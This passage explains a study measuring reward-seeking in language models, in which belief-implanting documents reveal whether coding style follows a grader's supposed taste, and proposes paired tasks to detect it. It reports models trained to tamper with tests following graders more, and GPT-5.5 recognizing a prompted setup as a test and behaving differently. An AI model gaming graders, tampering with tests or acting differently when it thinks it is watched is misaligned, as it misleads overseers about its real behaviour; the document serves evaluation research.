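Hits and false alarms show whether a model can tell when a handler is needed, but not whether it adds handlers because it expects whoever scores the code to like them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to test this. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

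The researchers make two copies of a model and train them on invented documents, such as style guides, articles and meeting transcripts. One copy reads that OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers try-except blocks with a fallback, while users prefer code that stops at once when something is wrong. The other copy reads the opposite. Each side of the disagreement has about 4,600 documents. These describe only what graders and users want, never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code for the same tasks:

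gap = share of programs with try-except when the grader prefers it − share when the grader opposes it

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap is in the users' favour. The study also compares the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with fictional EU laws. It tests two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) or loops.

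The documents have to describe a disagreement because models tend to assume that everyone wants the same thing. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only about an EU preference and concluded that the leadership shared it. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt because a model may disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three choices of style and 14 coding evaluations, grew during training, whichever party the grader disagreed with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on longer programming exercises.

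Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more. For comprehensions against loops, the average gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version whose training led it to tamper with tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Defensive coding showed the same trend in both models. These results are consistent with Karpathy's suspicion that reward-based training makes models afraid of exceptions, but the study doesn't test it, because it measures how models respond to a new belief and not where their usual exception handlers come from.

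To test for transfer, the experimenter could make two such copies of the untouched model and two of the model trained on readability, then give all four the paired tasks. The expected results depend on how the readability training changed the model.

| What training on readability changed | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate in the original test | Effect of reversing the grader's supposed preference |
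|---|---|---|
| Judgement about what the program needs | Rises | Small |
| A fixed habit of adding handlers | Changes little | Small |
| A habit of adding what graders seem to like | Changes little | Larger than before training |

Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose matters of style with no correct answer, so even a model trained to put the program first could use the grader's taste to break a tie. The paired tasks do have correct answers, which rules out this explanation. If a model writes a useless handler when the grader seems to like handlers, and omits a necessary one when the grader seems not to, it is putting the grader's taste ahead of the program. A model could do this even if its judgement looked excellent under ordinary conditions.

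A small gap doesn't by itself show concern for the program, because a fixed habit would also produce one. The gap may also mean the documents had little effect. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often repeat the new beliefs when asked but did not always use them while coding.

### Limits of the design

The paired tasks take a lot of work to build. Luo and colleagues started from 18,922 records of developers working with agents and adapted 200 pairs by hand, each with a reference solution and a list of what counts as unnecessary in each version. Few of those pairs concern redundant checks on guaranteed values, so a test with 100 pairs about error handling would need mostly new ones. Labeling mistakes also make real improvements look smaller. If 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, the model with better judgement would appear to have 74 hits and 26 false alarms, and its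 measured improvement would shrink from 30 points to 24.

A model may also recognize the test and behave differently. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated its conflict with the users' stated preference as a test and wrote the code users were said to prefer. Conveying the grader's preference through training documents instead makes this less likely, but the researchers are unsure whether it will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs. A model could also recognize paired tasks as a test if the key fact looked out of place in the project. Mixing them with ordinary tasks and never showing both versions in one session would help.

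Even a model that passed every part of the test might have learned a narrow rule, such as handling errors only when opening files. Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained directly on examples of minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of bugs of the types it was trained on, but only 45.8% of other types. To check for this, the experimenter can include kinds of failure that never appeared in training, and pairs in which both versions open a file but only one needs a handler. Success on those would be good evidence that the model can tell when a handler is needed. It would not prove that the model has internalized a concern for quality, because it could make the same choices for another reason, such as expecting a careful grader.
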